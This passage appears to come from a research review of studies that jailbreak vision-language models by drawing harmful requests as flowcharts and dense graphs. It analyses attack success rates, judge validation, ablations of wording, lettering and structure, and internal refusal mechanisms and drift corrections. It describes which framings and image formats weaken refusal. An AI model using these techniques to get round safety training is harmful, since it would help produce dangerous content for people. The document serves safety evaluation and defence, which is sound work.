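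Luo and colleagues checked their judge against three human reviewers on a sample of 300 answers. The judge and the reviewers agreed on whether the attack had succeeded in 99.7% of cases, or all but one. However, the reviewers divided the answers among themselves and discussed only the unclear ones, so normally only one person read each answer. The check therefore doesn't show how often two people would have agreed.

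The paper also draws the wrong conclusion from the one disagreement between its judge and its reviewers. It describes the judge as slightly more cautious and the reported rates as lower bounds, but the disagreement was over GPT-5-mini, for which the judge's ASR was 94%, higher than the reviewers' 92%.

High agreement is easier to reach when nearly all answers fall into the same class. The judge marked 283 of the 300 answers as successes, and the reviewers marked 282. Two raters who handed out labels at random in these proportions would already agree 89% of the time. Cohen's kappa is a measure that corrects for this:

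kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The counts in the graph study give a kappa of about 0.97, and people rarely agree with each other that well. Tan and colleagues had two people label each of 2,869 answers and report a kappa of 0.75. *MUSE* (2026), which describes a platform for multimodal safety tests, reports a kappa between two people of 0.56 or 0.69, depending on the cut-off between acceptable and unacceptable answers. The reviewers of the dense graphs followed rules that mirrored the judge's, which may have raised the kappa, and most of their cases may have been easy.

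Answers to questions with images may be harder to judge than answers to text-only questions. In *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (Noe, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026), two native speakers rated answers on a five-point scale. Their agreement, measured by a weighted kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.81 for text-only questions and 0.68 for questions with images. The study also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash as judges. They agreed more closely with people when given a reference answer, but they still missed many unsafe answers.

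A judge model can also agree with people on most answers and still make all its errors in one direction. In *Reading Scene States* (2026), three people labelled the same 50 answers, and the judge, GPT-4o mini, agreed with their majority on 46 of them (92%). The judge did not count the other four as harmful, though most of the people did, so its labels gave an ASR of 72% and the majority's gave 80%. The three people also disagreed on some answers, and their individual labels gave ASRs from 76% to 82%.

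Automatic judges seem to do worst on harmless requests about sensitive subjects. When Tan and colleagues had models answer such requests, their judges, by majority vote, wrongly flagged 23% of the harmless answers and missed 42% of the harmful ones. This is a concern for any test that includes medical or legal advice.

The judge a study uses also matters, as does whether anyone has checked that judge on the same kind of attack. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) found that three existing safety classifiers often reached different decisions about the same request or answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges that do well in ordinary validation can fall close to chance when the type of attack and the tested model change.

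### How much of this is chance?

With only 50 requests, the particular choice of requests can shift a result by several points. The simplest formula for a 95% confidence interval gives −1% to 9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 4%, which can't be right, since a rate can't be negative. Wilson's method, which gives 1% to 13%, avoids this problem. For a measured rate p and n requests, with z = 1.96, the interval is

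[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

The 95% Wilson interval for GPT-4o's 30% of 50 requests runs from about 19% to 44%. Its midpoint is 0.338 / 1.077 = 0.314 and its margin is 0.133 / 1.077 = 0.123, where 1.077 is 1 + z²/n.

Chance can't explain the gap between GPT-4o's 93% in the graph study and 44% in the other study, because the confidence interval for the 93% begins at 86%. Chance is a much bigger problem for results by category. Claude gave harmful answers to six of the ten graphs in the hate speech category, which gives an interval of 31% to 83%.

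### Did GPT-4o itself change?

The flowchart study used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the graph study used the November version. OpenAI may have changed the model's refusal behavior between the two, but neither study ran both versions on the same images, so their results don't show how much of the disagreement comes from the update.

There is indirect evidence that differences other than the model version can matter a lot. With one attempt per request, the same November version had an ASR 24 to 37 points lower on Li and colleagues' mind maps and tables than on the dense graphs. The update may still have had an effect, but the version alone can't determine the rate.

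A version date doesn't fully describe a commercial system. Noe and colleagues reached GPT-5 through Microsoft's Azure service, whose content filter rejected some requests, so they received no answer to those. The refusal rate depends on whether a study counts such cases as refusals or leaves them out. *MUSE* had the same problem with its judge, as a content filter blocked 30 of the 170 items in its validation sample, leaving them without a usable label.

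### What would a comparable test fix in advance?

To find out whether GPT-4o's attack success rate on diagrams is closer to 30% or to 93%, researchers would first have to fix the set of requests, leaving out any that the provider's rules allow a model to answer. They would then make the images without testing them on any of the models being compared. They could also adapt the images to each model, using the same number of rounds for each, and report those results separately.

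To make studies easier to compare, researchers would give each model the same number of tries. The main figure could be the share of single answers that are harmful, shown next to the share of requests that get a harmful answer in at least one of several tries. Researchers should also test typed requests and one older kind of image with the same procedure, because these tests showed how much the two GPT-4o studies differ in ways unrelated to their diagrams. They would also report the model's dated version, the service they used to access it, and how they counted blocked requests.

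Researchers should write down their definition of a harmful answer before anyone sees the results. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each model and, where relevant, for each kind of attack. *EviSafe* (2026) comes closer to a proper check than the diagram studies do. It compared its judge with people in a blinded audit of 200 records, sampled across different kinds of case, and found 92.5% agreement and a kappa of 0.89 on the main decision. Having at least two people read every answer would also show how much the definition leaves to personal judgement.

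The number of requests should depend on the size of the difference researchers want to detect. On flowcharts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a rate of 4% and GPT-4o mini 10%. If those are the true rates, a study that treats the two samples as independent needs about 280 requests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For the dense graphs, where Claude had 82% and GPT-4o 93%, it would need about 140 per model.

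## Is it the diagram, the image or the wording that weakens refusal?

Turning a typed request into a flowchart puts it in an image, connects its parts with boxes and arrows, and usually changes the wording to fit the labels. Any of these changes could weaken refusal, so a high attack success rate (ASR) on diagrams doesn't show that the diagram structure is the cause. Finding the cause requires changing one thing at a time, which the two main diagram studies only partly did.

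### From a typed request to a flowchart

Zhang, Sun and colleagues gave seven models the same 50 requests in three forms: the typed request alone, the typed request with a list of steps that a language model had written, and a flowchart of the request and those steps.

| ASR | Typed request | Typed request with steps | Flowchart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2% | 36% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 30% |
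| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT (open) | 6% | 16% | 92% |
| InternVL-2.5 (open) | 0% | 6% | 90% |
| Qwen2-VL (open) | 0% | 0% | 90% |

The typed steps alone, without an image, raised Gemini's harmful answers from one to 18, so images don't explain all of its increase. This may be because a half-written answer is easier to continue than to refuse. GPT-4o, Claude and Qwen2-VL gave no harmful answers to the typed steps, so for them the extra content alone wasn't enough to weaken refusal.

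The flowchart column counts the best of three charts per request, which inflates its figures somewhat. Claude's 4% is only two requests and could easily be chance.

The flowcharts also came with a typed message that urged the model to answer as fully as possible and played down ethical limits. The typed requests apparently didn't include this message, so it may account for some of the rise. Sending it with the typed requests would have settled this, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

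A smaller experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the diagram. The researchers put the steps in an image in every condition and changed only what surrounded the steps. They tested only one model, Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL.

| What the image contained | ASR on Qwen2-VL | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 32% | 21–46% |
| Text in boxes | 50% | 37–63% |
| Text in boxes joined by arrows | 88% | 76–94% |

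The intervals again use Wilson's method. The first two overlap a good deal, so the effect of the boxes could be chance, but the effect of the arrows is too large to be chance. The model's ASR on a single flowchart layout is also 88%, so the best-of-three rule doesn't seem to have inflated the result. This is the best evidence that the layout of a diagram weakens refusal beyond the effects of the words and the image, though it comes from one small open model.

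Arrows matter a lot even to a model that reads them badly, so they may work partly as a sign that the task is to explain a diagram, and only partly through the order they convey. In *Do Vision-Language Models Really Understand Visual Language?*, Hou, Giledereli and colleagues (2024) gave models four-option multiple-choice questions about simple artificial diagrams. Qwen2-VL-7B identified which label appeared in a diagram 97.6% of the time, but which two labels an arrow connected only 59.8% of the time. Drawing the arrows between the wrong boxes would help to separate the effect of having arrows from the effect of the order they convey, but the flowchart study didn't include that test.

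### Rewording accounts for part of the rise

Luo and colleagues ran more control conditions than anyone else who has tested diagrams on commercial models. They sent the requests in five forms: the original text, a reworded version that seemed to come from a professional or creative setting, the reworded text with an unrelated photograph, a picture of the reworded text, and a dense graph made from it.

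| ASR | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, typed | 30% | 29% | 33% | 29% | 26% | 27.7% |
| Reworded, typed | 60% | 38% | 38% | 55% | 70% | 51.7% |
| Reworded, with an unrelated photograph | 41% | 37% | 28% | 37% | 78% | 47.8% |
| Reworded, as rendered text | 57% | 43% | 42% | 29% | 77% | 53.0% |
| Dense graph | 93% | 90% | 95% | 82% | 97% | 92.0% |

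Rewording alone, without an image, added 24 points to the average. It had a large effect on Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude, but added only 5 points for GPT-5 and 9 for GPT-5-mini. The sixth model is the open Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

Turning the reworded text into a picture changed the average attack success rate (ASR) by about one percentage point, because large changes in individual models offset each other. Claude's ASR fell from 55% to 29%, while Qwen2.5-VL's rose from 49% to 70%.

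The graphs had an ASR 39 points higher than rendered text on average, and 53 points higher for both GPT-5 and Claude. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the graph's structure, but the graphs also differed from the rendered text in other ways. A language model broke each reworded request into parts and wrote the labels, which added content and changed the wording again. If a graph was refused during preparation, the software could also disguise sensitive words. The graphs had also gone through the screening described earlier, while the rendered text had not. Any of these differences could account for some of the 39 points.

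The graphs came with a typed message that presented the task as a contest. When the study replaced it with a neutral message, the number of successes changed by at most one in 20 for any model. Removing the colours or changing the background moved the ASR by no more than six points. So neither the contest nor the colour scheme explains the high rates.

But the appearance of the text can matter. Zhang, Sun and colleagues' altered flowcharts, which raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ASR from 4% to as much as 28%, differed from the originals only in their lettering. The change had little effect on GPT-4o and Gemini, so it mattered mainly for the model that otherwise refused most reliably. The study doesn't establish why. Even a perfect comparison of one flowchart with one typed request would therefore partly measure the effect of how that flowchart looks.

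### An image alone often makes models more cautious

In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the mere presence of an image weakens refusal. They attached the same blank picture to typed requests without changing the wording. One set contained 100 harmless requests related to deception or harassment, which models sometimes refuse by mistake.

Adding the blank picture made models refuse harmless requests far more often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 12% of them without the picture and 63% with it. GPT-4o mini went from 12% to 46%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from 11% to 34%. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no clear change. On a matched set of harmful requests, the blank picture lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 5 to 18 points. This is the opposite of what we would expect if images simply bypassed refusal, though some open models showed no effect and two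 showed the reverse.

It also fits Luo and colleagues' results for photographs. An unrelated photograph lowered the ASR by 19 points for GPT-4o, 18 for Claude and 10 for GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Flash's ASR, which hardly changed with the blank picture, rose by 8 points. If the graphs made the models similarly cautious, whatever in the graphs weakened refusal had to outweigh that effect.

An image's content affects refusal more than its presence does. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tested ten models with combinations of three kinds of typed message and eight image conditions. When the typed message was openly harmful, five of the ten models refused more than 90% of the time whatever the image was. When the typed message was neutral and the harm lay in the image, models refused between 61% and 100% of harmful text rendered as an image, but only between 10% and 93% of harmful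 photographs and similar pictures. Since these models still refused written words in an image fairly often, there is reason to doubt that the move from text to image is the whole explanation.

In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) made the most careful attempt to find out which property of an image weakens refusal. They tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 313 harmful requests. Their images were mostly rendered text and composites of many small pictures rather than diagrams. They kept the harmful instruction identical, character for character, and measured several properties of each image before sending it.

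Typed harmful requests rarely succeeded on most of the models, with or without an unrelated harmless image. Images from published attacks raised the attack success rate substantially, but the researchers could trace this to a single property in only one case. On the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, replacing pictures related to the request with unrelated ones lowered the attack success rate by about 12 points. Even this result doesn't show whether the drop came from the topic of the pictures or from how well they fit the text.

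They also found that two versions of what was meant to be the same kind of composite, which differed in padding and borders, had attack success rates 19 points apart on the open model Gemma 3 4B. That result is less certain because it comes from one answer per request. Still, it resembles the effect of lettering on Claude, and it suggests that similar gaps between other images may come from minor formatting differences rather than structure.

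### The comparison nobody has published

A request can take the form of sentences or a graph, and either form can be typed or put in an image. Luo and colleagues' averages cover three of these four combinations.

| Average ASR | Sentences | Graph |
|---|---|---|
| Typed | 51.7% | Not tested |
| In an image | 53.0% | 92.0% |

A diagram can also be written as text markup, which lists the boxes and the links between them and can be turned into a drawing by a program. For the tea flowchart, one line might link "Pour water in" to "Wait 4 minutes", and another might link "Strong enough?" to "Fill cup" if the answer is yes. The markup has the same labels and links as the drawing, but the model receives it as ordinary text.

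Giving models the same harmful graph as text markup, with the same accompanying message and number of tries, would show how much the drawing itself contributes:

effect of the drawing = ASR(graph as image) − ASR(graph as markup)

If the markup's ASR were near 92%, the image would be irrelevant, and the structure or the rewritten labels would be the cause. If it were near 52%, the graph would weaken refusal only when drawn. To separate the effect of the structure from that of the labels, researchers would also need to submit the labels' exact wording as a plain text list.

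No study appears to have published this comparison for harmful diagrams. The material for it should already exist, because Luo and colleagues, like Zhang, Sun and colleagues, used programs that draw charts from text. The closest substitute is Tan and colleagues' study, which compared three-panel comics with text-only versions of the same stories. The text alone could have much of the comics' effect, so markup may likewise have much of the graphs' effect. But the result may not carry over, because a story has a setting and characters and a graph doesn't.

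The markup test would have its own complication, because models often understand markup better than drawings. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Text Replace Vision?*, asked the open model Qwen3.5-122B 720 questions about 240 harmless diagrams. It answered 87% correctly from text that described the diagram's structure, and at most 29% from the image. Part of that gap arose because some questions asked for the name of a relation that wasn't printed in the drawing. But the model also did poorly when it had to transcribe the diagram first and then say which boxes led to a given box. It answered 25% of those questions correctly from its own transcript and 86% from the original structure.

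So a higher ASR for markup could mean that the model understood more of the requests. A lower ASR would be easier to interpret, since the model would be refusing more often, or answering more safely, despite having a clearer version of the request. Small, clean diagrams would reduce this difference in understanding. The same study found that the model could reach nearly perfect accuracy by either route on harmless flowcharts of short computer programs.

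### Do complex diagrams overload the model?

Luo and colleagues offer a specific explanation for their results, which they call structural cognitive overload. In their account, working out a complicated graph uses up attention that the model would otherwise give to its safety rules. They measure complexity with an index:

complexity = number of links × log₂(number of boxes)

The tea flowchart has seven boxes, counting the diamond, and seven arrows, so it scores 7 × log₂ 7, or about 20. That puts it at the top of the lowest of the paper's six bands. GPT-5's ASR was 43% for graphs in that band, 58% in the next, and between 94% and 96% in the four above that. Luo and colleagues interpret the jump as the point where the model becomes overloaded.

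They also cut down the graphs for 50 of the requests. With no more than five boxes left, the ASR fell by 30 to 74 points, depending on the model. GPT-5 had the largest fall, from 98% to 24%, which is lower than its rate for the reworded requests in typed form. (They support the theory with measurements from inside two open models as well, which belong with the question of how refusal works internally.)

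These results show that very small graphs worked less well, but they don't show that overload is the reason. Removing most of a graph's boxes also removes most of its content, so the model may have less to build on, or the few remaining labels may state the request more plainly. The comparison is also uneven. The smallest graphs covered only 30 requests, which the researchers picked by hand because the original meaning had survived. They had also screened the full graphs but not the reduced ones, which gave the full graphs an advantage, at least for GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-VL.

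The results of less drastic cuts are harder to fit to the theory. Removing many of the boxes changed the ASR by no more than four points for four of the six models. The same change lowered GPT-5's ASR to 84% but raised Claude's to 100%. If complexity were suppressing Claude's refusals, simplifying the graphs should have restored some of them.

Luo and colleagues suggest that removing the less important boxes made the core of the request stand out. They may well be right. If so, Claude gave no harmful answer to some of the full graphs because it couldn't make out the request, not because of its safety training. That would also help explain why so few of Claude's safe answers in this study were refusals.

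The flowchart study fits the theory less well. Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested versions of their flowcharts with only a single step, which presumably had two boxes and one arrow. Such a chart scores 1 on the index above and seems too simple to overload a model. Yet the best-of-three ASR was still 86% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 88% for Qwen2-VL, compared with 94% and 90% for the full flowcharts.

GPT-4o's results are more consistent with an effect of complexity. It gave harmful answers to seven of the 50 requests when the flowcharts had one step, and to 15 when they had all their steps. But a longer flowchart also already contains more of the answer, and the study didn't separate the effects of length and content. For Gemini, the attack success rate with a single layout didn't rise steadily with the number of steps.

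The amount of visual input alone doesn't seem to weaken refusal. Zhang, Feng and colleagues attached blank pictures of three sizes, up to 2,304 visual tokens, to harmless but sensitive requests and sent them to the open model Qwen3-VL-8B. The model refused 54% of the requests without a picture, and 73%, 76% and 86% as the picture got larger. Padding the requests with a similar number of text tokens never raised refusals above 54%. This doesn't refute the overload theory, because a blank picture has no structure to work out, but it means the theory can't rest on the number of tokens alone.

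A fair test would vary the amount of structure while keeping the request equally legible. Chen and colleagues first varied the number of tiles in a composite image and got large changes in ASR, but then noticed that the request's visibility had also changed. When they corrected for this, the number of regions had no detectable effect. They treat the question as open, and their images weren't diagrams, so the result is only indirect evidence against overload in graphs. It does suggest that anyone who claims a complexity effect should first show that legibility stayed constant.

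### Are models that read diagrams better less safe?

Luo and colleagues also argue that models with better diagram reasoning are easier to attack, because only a capable model tries to work out the whole graph and so gets overloaded. They call this the competency-vulnerability paradox. Their main evidence is that two smaller open models had lower ASRs (57% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 16% for Llama 3.2 11B) than the six larger models in the main test (82% to 97%).

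There is a simpler explanation, which is that a model can't answer a request it can't read. In most cases,

ASR = P(understands) × P(answers harmfully, given understanding)

The first factor is the share of drawn requests that the model understands, and the second is the share of those that it answers harmfully. The equation leaves out harmful answers to requests the model has misunderstood. A model might give such an answer by picking up the subject from a few labels and filling in the rest from its training, but the equation is accurate enough to show the problem.

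Suppose that two invented models, C and D, each receive 100 harmful diagrams.

| Invented figures | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Understands | 90 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Answers harmfully, given understanding | 1 in 3 | 3 in 4 |
| **ASR** | **30%** | **30%** |
| ASR if it understood 90 of 100 | 30% | 67.5% |

Both have an ASR of 30%. Model C read 60 of the requests and recognised them as harmful, or at least didn't answer them harmfully, while Model D did so with only ten. If Model D's developer improved only the model's vision, its second factor wouldn't change, but its ASR would more than double, and better reading would appear to have made it less safe.

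Llama 3.2 11B may be a real example of Model D. In *Beyond End-to-End VLMs*, Ye, Dash and colleagues (2024) asked several models 2,005 questions about harmless flowcharts, and Llama answered 8.3% correctly. These questions differed from the harmful requests, and a model may grasp the gist of a diagram without being able to count its arrows, so 8.3% isn't an estimate of the first factor. But if Llama understood a fifth of the dense graphs, its ASR of 16% would mean that it gave harmful answers to 80% of those it understood. Llama would then be about as safe as Claude Sonnet 4, rather than much safer.

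Even capable models have trouble reading an image if it is bad enough. When Luo and colleagues shrank their graphs until the text was barely legible, the attack success rate fell by 44 to 68 points for all six models, but that doesn't mean the models became safer.

The equation also sets limits that don't depend on guesses. Neither factor can be more than 100%, so neither can be lower than the ASR. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an ASR of 97% on the dense graphs, so it understood at least 97% of them (within three tries) and gave harmful answers to at least 97% of those it understood. Reading ability can explain only small differences in ASR among the five commercial models in that study, except perhaps for Claude. It also doesn't explain why the models gave harmful answers to so many of the graphs they understood.

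Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads well but is still hard to attack. Three of the models in the flowchart study also took Ye and colleagues' reading test.

| Model | Correct answers about harmless flowcharts | ASR on harmful flowcharts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.6% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 65.7% | 30% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 53.4% | 90% |

The better readers among the three models had lower ASRs, the reverse of what the paradox predicts. Three models are too few to establish that better readers are generally safer, and these three differ in many other ways, including how much safety training they had. But they do show that a model can read flowcharts well without having a high ASR. Even if Claude had understood only half of the harmful flowcharts, it would have given harmful answers to just 8% of the ones it understood.

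Reading ability also involves more than one skill. Ye and colleagues had the models transcribe 50 flowcharts into text markup and scored the results with F1, which penalises both missing and invented items and has a maximum of 1. GPT-4o scored 0.98 for boxes and 0.93 for links, Claude scored 0.95 and 0.87, and Llama 3.2 11B scored 0.49 and 0.19.

Every model in that test had more trouble with connections than with boxes, and Hou and colleagues found the same in their artificial diagrams. GPT-4o identified text labels correctly 99.2% of the time but connections only 76.6% of the time. The models did better with the connections in real diagrams from science textbooks and similar sources, mainly because they could use background knowledge of the subject. When the researchers removed the connections, the models filled them in from that knowledge. They tended to ignore the drawing when its connections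 contradicted what they had learned.

A harmful answer may not show that a model understood the flowchart. If the labels name a familiar procedure, the model could answer without following the arrows, much as a person could make tea from the seven labels alone. It then wouldn't be working through the structure in the way the overload theory requires. The theory seems more plausible for unfamiliar procedures, where the labels don't give the order away, but the diagram studies don't separate familiar procedures from unfamiliar ones.

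Researchers working on other kinds of input have begun to measure the two factors separately. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), a test collection for models that handle sound and video, recommends checking whether a model understood a request before judging whether it answered safely. *The Side Effects of Being Smart* (2026) classified models' safe answers to requests spread over several images. Harmless misunderstandings made up 46.5% of the safe answers from LLaVA-1.5, an early open model, but 6.0% of those from the newer Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Most of the newer model's safe answers were evasions, in which it recognised the harmful request but gave a general reply.

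*Safety for Whom?* (2026) goes further by using separate questions to check whether the model understood the requested action and its potential harm. It sorts each response by whether the model understood and whether it refused. The two commercial models understood most of the spoken requests, while no open model understood more than about half. A refusal without understanding counts as a reflex rather than good judgement. None of the flowchart or graph studies has published such a breakdown, so for diagrams the second factor can only be bounded.

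## Why does refusal learned from text not carry over fully to diagrams?

Behavioural tests show that diagrams often weaken refusal, but they don't show what happens inside the model. Researchers have looked inside models for three possible causes, more than one of which could apply to the same model. Images may shift a model's internal state away from the region where refusal training on text took effect. Refusal may depend on recognising particular words. Reading a diagram may leave too little attention for safety instructions.

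All the internal evidence comes from open models, whose weights researchers can download and inspect. Applying it to GPT, Claude and Gemini is inference.

### The refusal direction

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, its activations. With d numbers in the list, the activations are a point in a space of d dimensions. Researchers usually take the activations at the last token of a request x, written h(x), because by then the model has processed the whole request. The refusal direction r is a difference between two averages:

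r = average h(x) for requests the model refuses − average h(x) for requests it answers

Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that this direction plays a causal role in refusal. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) summarises their finding that removing the direction from a model's activations disables refusal and adding it induces refusal.

Cosine similarity measures how closely an input's activations line up with the direction:

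cos(h, r) = (h · r) / (|h| |r|)

It is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal), and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Suppose a model has only two dimensions. The typed requests it refuses average (5, 1) and those it answers average (1, 1), so their difference, r, is (4, 0). The first number measures how far an input has moved towards refusal, and the second measures how much it resembles a diagram. The model refuses whenever the first number is above 3.

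| Invented input | Activations | Distance along r | Cosine similarity to r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed harmful request | (4, 1) | 4 | 0.97 |
| Harmful flowchart A | (0.5, 6) | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| Harmful flowchart B | (4, 48) | 4 | 0.08 |

Flowchart A is harmful, but its activations lie at about 85 degrees to the refusal direction, and the model answers it. Flowchart B has the same cosine similarity, but the model refuses it because its activations extend as far along the refusal direction as those of the typed request. A low cosine similarity can therefore mean that the refusal signal is missing, or only that other parts of the activations have grown. Real models normally rescale their activations before each layer uses them, so it isn't obvious whether cosine similarity or distance along the refusal direction matters more.

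Treating refusal as a single direction is also a simplification. *Compositional Unalignment* cites later work that found several safety directions, and other work showing that models encode harmfulness separately from refusal. A model might therefore represent a flowchart as harmful and still not refuse the request.

### Do images shift activations away from refusal?

In *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how far images and sound move a model's activations, and whether this movement weakens refusal. They tested Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, MiniCPM-o-4.5 and Qwen3-Omni-30B, three open models that accept text, images and audio. They computed the refusal direction by comparing harmful typed requests from AdvBench that the model refused with those it answered.

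To measure the drift, they took 472 harmful requests that Omni-SafetyBench supplies in many forms, including pictures, speech and video. They averaged the change in activations from the typed version to the other versions:

raw drift = average of [ h(other version) − h(typed version) ]

Then they removed the part of this drift that lay along the refusal direction:

g = raw drift − [ (raw drift · r) / |r|² ] r

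In the invented example, the raw drift from the typed request to flowchart A is (−3.5, 5), and the second step reduces this to (0, 5). By construction, g measures only sideways movement and excludes any direct loss of the refusal signal.

The next step was to see whether refusal works less well for inputs that have drifted further. Guo and colleagues grouped harmful inputs with similar drift and checked how well the refusal direction still separated those the model refused from those it answered. Their measure, conditional refusal separability, is an average of silhouette scores. For each input, a is its average distance along r from the other inputs in its own group, and b is its average distance from the inputs in the other group:

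silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

If a model refuses inputs at 4 and 5 and answers inputs at 1 and 2, the average score is 0.66. If it refuses inputs at 2 and 3 and answers inputs at 1.5 and 2.5, the two groups overlap and the average score falls to −0.25.

In all three models, separability fell and the attack success rate (ASR) rose as drift increased. However, refusal directions computed separately for text, images and the other forms were very similar, especially in the last layer. The models therefore seem to use much the same refusal direction for images as for text, but it separates the two groups less well for images.

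This is only a correlation, so Guo and colleagues also subtracted some of the drift from the activations while the model was processing the input:

corrected h = h − λg

Here λ sets the strength of the correction. In the invented example, subtracting all of the drift moves flowchart A from (0.5, 6) to (0.5, 1), which is no closer to refusal. But in the real models, the later layers then moved the activations towards refusal without further correction, much more for harmful inputs than for harmless ones. This suggests that the later layers can still detect the harm once the input's activations look more like those of text.

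ReGap is a correction method that uses this effect without changing the model's weights. It first runs the model on the input with a small correction and measures how far a later layer moves towards refusal. If the movement passes a threshold, ReGap applies a stronger correction before the model answers. Otherwise, it applies a weaker one.

| ASR reported by Guo and colleagues | Omni-SafetyBench images, before | After ReGap | MM-SafetyBench, before | After ReGap |
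|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 82.1% | 17.1% | 76.8% | 14.2% |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 86.4% | 30.6% | 69.8% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 83.8% | 48.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% |

These rates count every answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, the shortcut that Ren and colleagues criticised. The Omni-SafetyBench figures cover only requests that the model understood, so misreadings don't lower them.

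The large reductions are good evidence that drift helps to cause the failures. The correction adds no refusal signal at the layer where it acts, and accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a set of questions about images, rose slightly in all three models. (Adding the refusal direction itself lowered the ASR further in the two smaller models, but it also cut Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on MMMU-Pro from 25.0% to 9.2%.)

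Drift in this narrow sense isn't the whole explanation, though. After correction, Qwen3-Omni still failed to refuse almost half of the image requests it understood, and MiniCPM barely improved on MM-SafetyBench. An older method, ShiftDC, instead restores the component along the refusal direction that an image removes. On MM-SafetyBench it lowered MiniCPM's ASR to 57.6% and Qwen3-Omni's to 26.9%, both lower than with ReGap. So the direct loss of refusal signal, which the definition of g leaves out, probably matters too. Guo and colleagues don't report a test that subtracts a random vector of the same size, which would show how much of the effect is specific to drift.

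Not every image makes a model less likely to refuse. The blank pictures in the previous section made most models more cautious, and Zhang, Feng and colleagues found that irrelevant images affected refusal even when the researchers told the model to ignore them.

*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) may explain why refusal learned from text doesn't fully carry over to diagrams. It took refusal directions derived from text and applied them to images in Gemma 3, Qwen3-VL and InternVL 3.5. Strengthening the direction made the models refuse more harmful inputs but also more safe ones, because images share a component that points partly along the refusal direction. Subtracting this component separated harmful images from safe ones more clearly. An image might therefore make a model more inclined to refuse in general but less able to tell harmful content from harmless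 content.

*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) supports the idea that the capacity to refuse is present but inactive. In Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B, typed harmful requests reliably activated the computation behind refusal, but risky combinations of image and text often didn't. Adding directions taken from typed requests made the models more likely to refuse the risky combinations and had less effect on harmless inputs.

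Guo and colleagues don't describe any flowcharts or graphs among their inputs. A diagram is an image, so it presumably causes some drift, but it is unknown whether boxes and arrows cause more than a plain picture of text does.

### Does refusal depend on recognised words?

If words trigger refusal, a picture of something harmful should have less effect than a written description of it. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* tested this on ten open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. It took 472 harmful requests and paired images related to them with unrelated harmless questions. Ideally, the models should have answered these questions, so the refusal rates below show what triggers a refusal, not how safe each model is.

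| Refusals of a harmless question | With an ordinary photo | With a harmful picture | With a harmful request as rendered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 18.4% | 18.6% | 32.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 37.1% | 41.6% | 59.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 17.7% | 25.4% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 8.8% | 24.8% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.8% | 17.5% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 10.8% | 17.5% | 10.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 7.3% | 5.5% | 19.4% |
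| InternVL3.5-14B | 7.1% | 8.4% | 18.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 19.2% | 17.4% | 32.1% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 2.2% | 3.5% | 11.7% |

When a harmless question came with a harmful picture, nine of the ten models refused less than 26% of the time. When the harm was in rendered text instead, refusal rates ranged from about 10% to 60%. Eight models refused more often with harmful text than with harmful pictures, while the two Qwen3.5 models did the opposite.

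The effect of harmful pictures looks even smaller when they are compared with ordinary photos. Replacing an ordinary photo with a harmful picture changed the refusal rate by less than two points in five of the models, and by more than ten points only in Qwen3-VL-32B.

The study then searched for the neurons behind these refusals. A neuron here means a single number in one part of a layer, and each model has about a million candidates. The search had three steps:

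1. Find neurons whose activity differs between harmful requests that the model refuses and safe requests that it answers.
2. Replace each one's activity with its average on safe requests, and check whether the model becomes less likely to begin a refusal than when the same is done to randomly chosen neurons.
3. Switch off the confirmed neurons and search again, because others may take over their work.

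The search found between 48 and 130 neurons per model for typed requests, with an average of 88, but between zero and nine for harmful images paired with a neutral message. Switching off the few visual neurons often lowered refusal of images similar to those used in the search, but changed refusal by at most 6.3 points on a different set of images.

Models' refusal of harmful pictures also depends at least partly on the text neurons. Switching them off lowered refusals by an average of 43 points for openly harmful typed messages and 20 points for harmful pictures with a neutral message. Switching off the visual neurons had no consistent effect on either, so the study found no comparable group of neurons for images alone.

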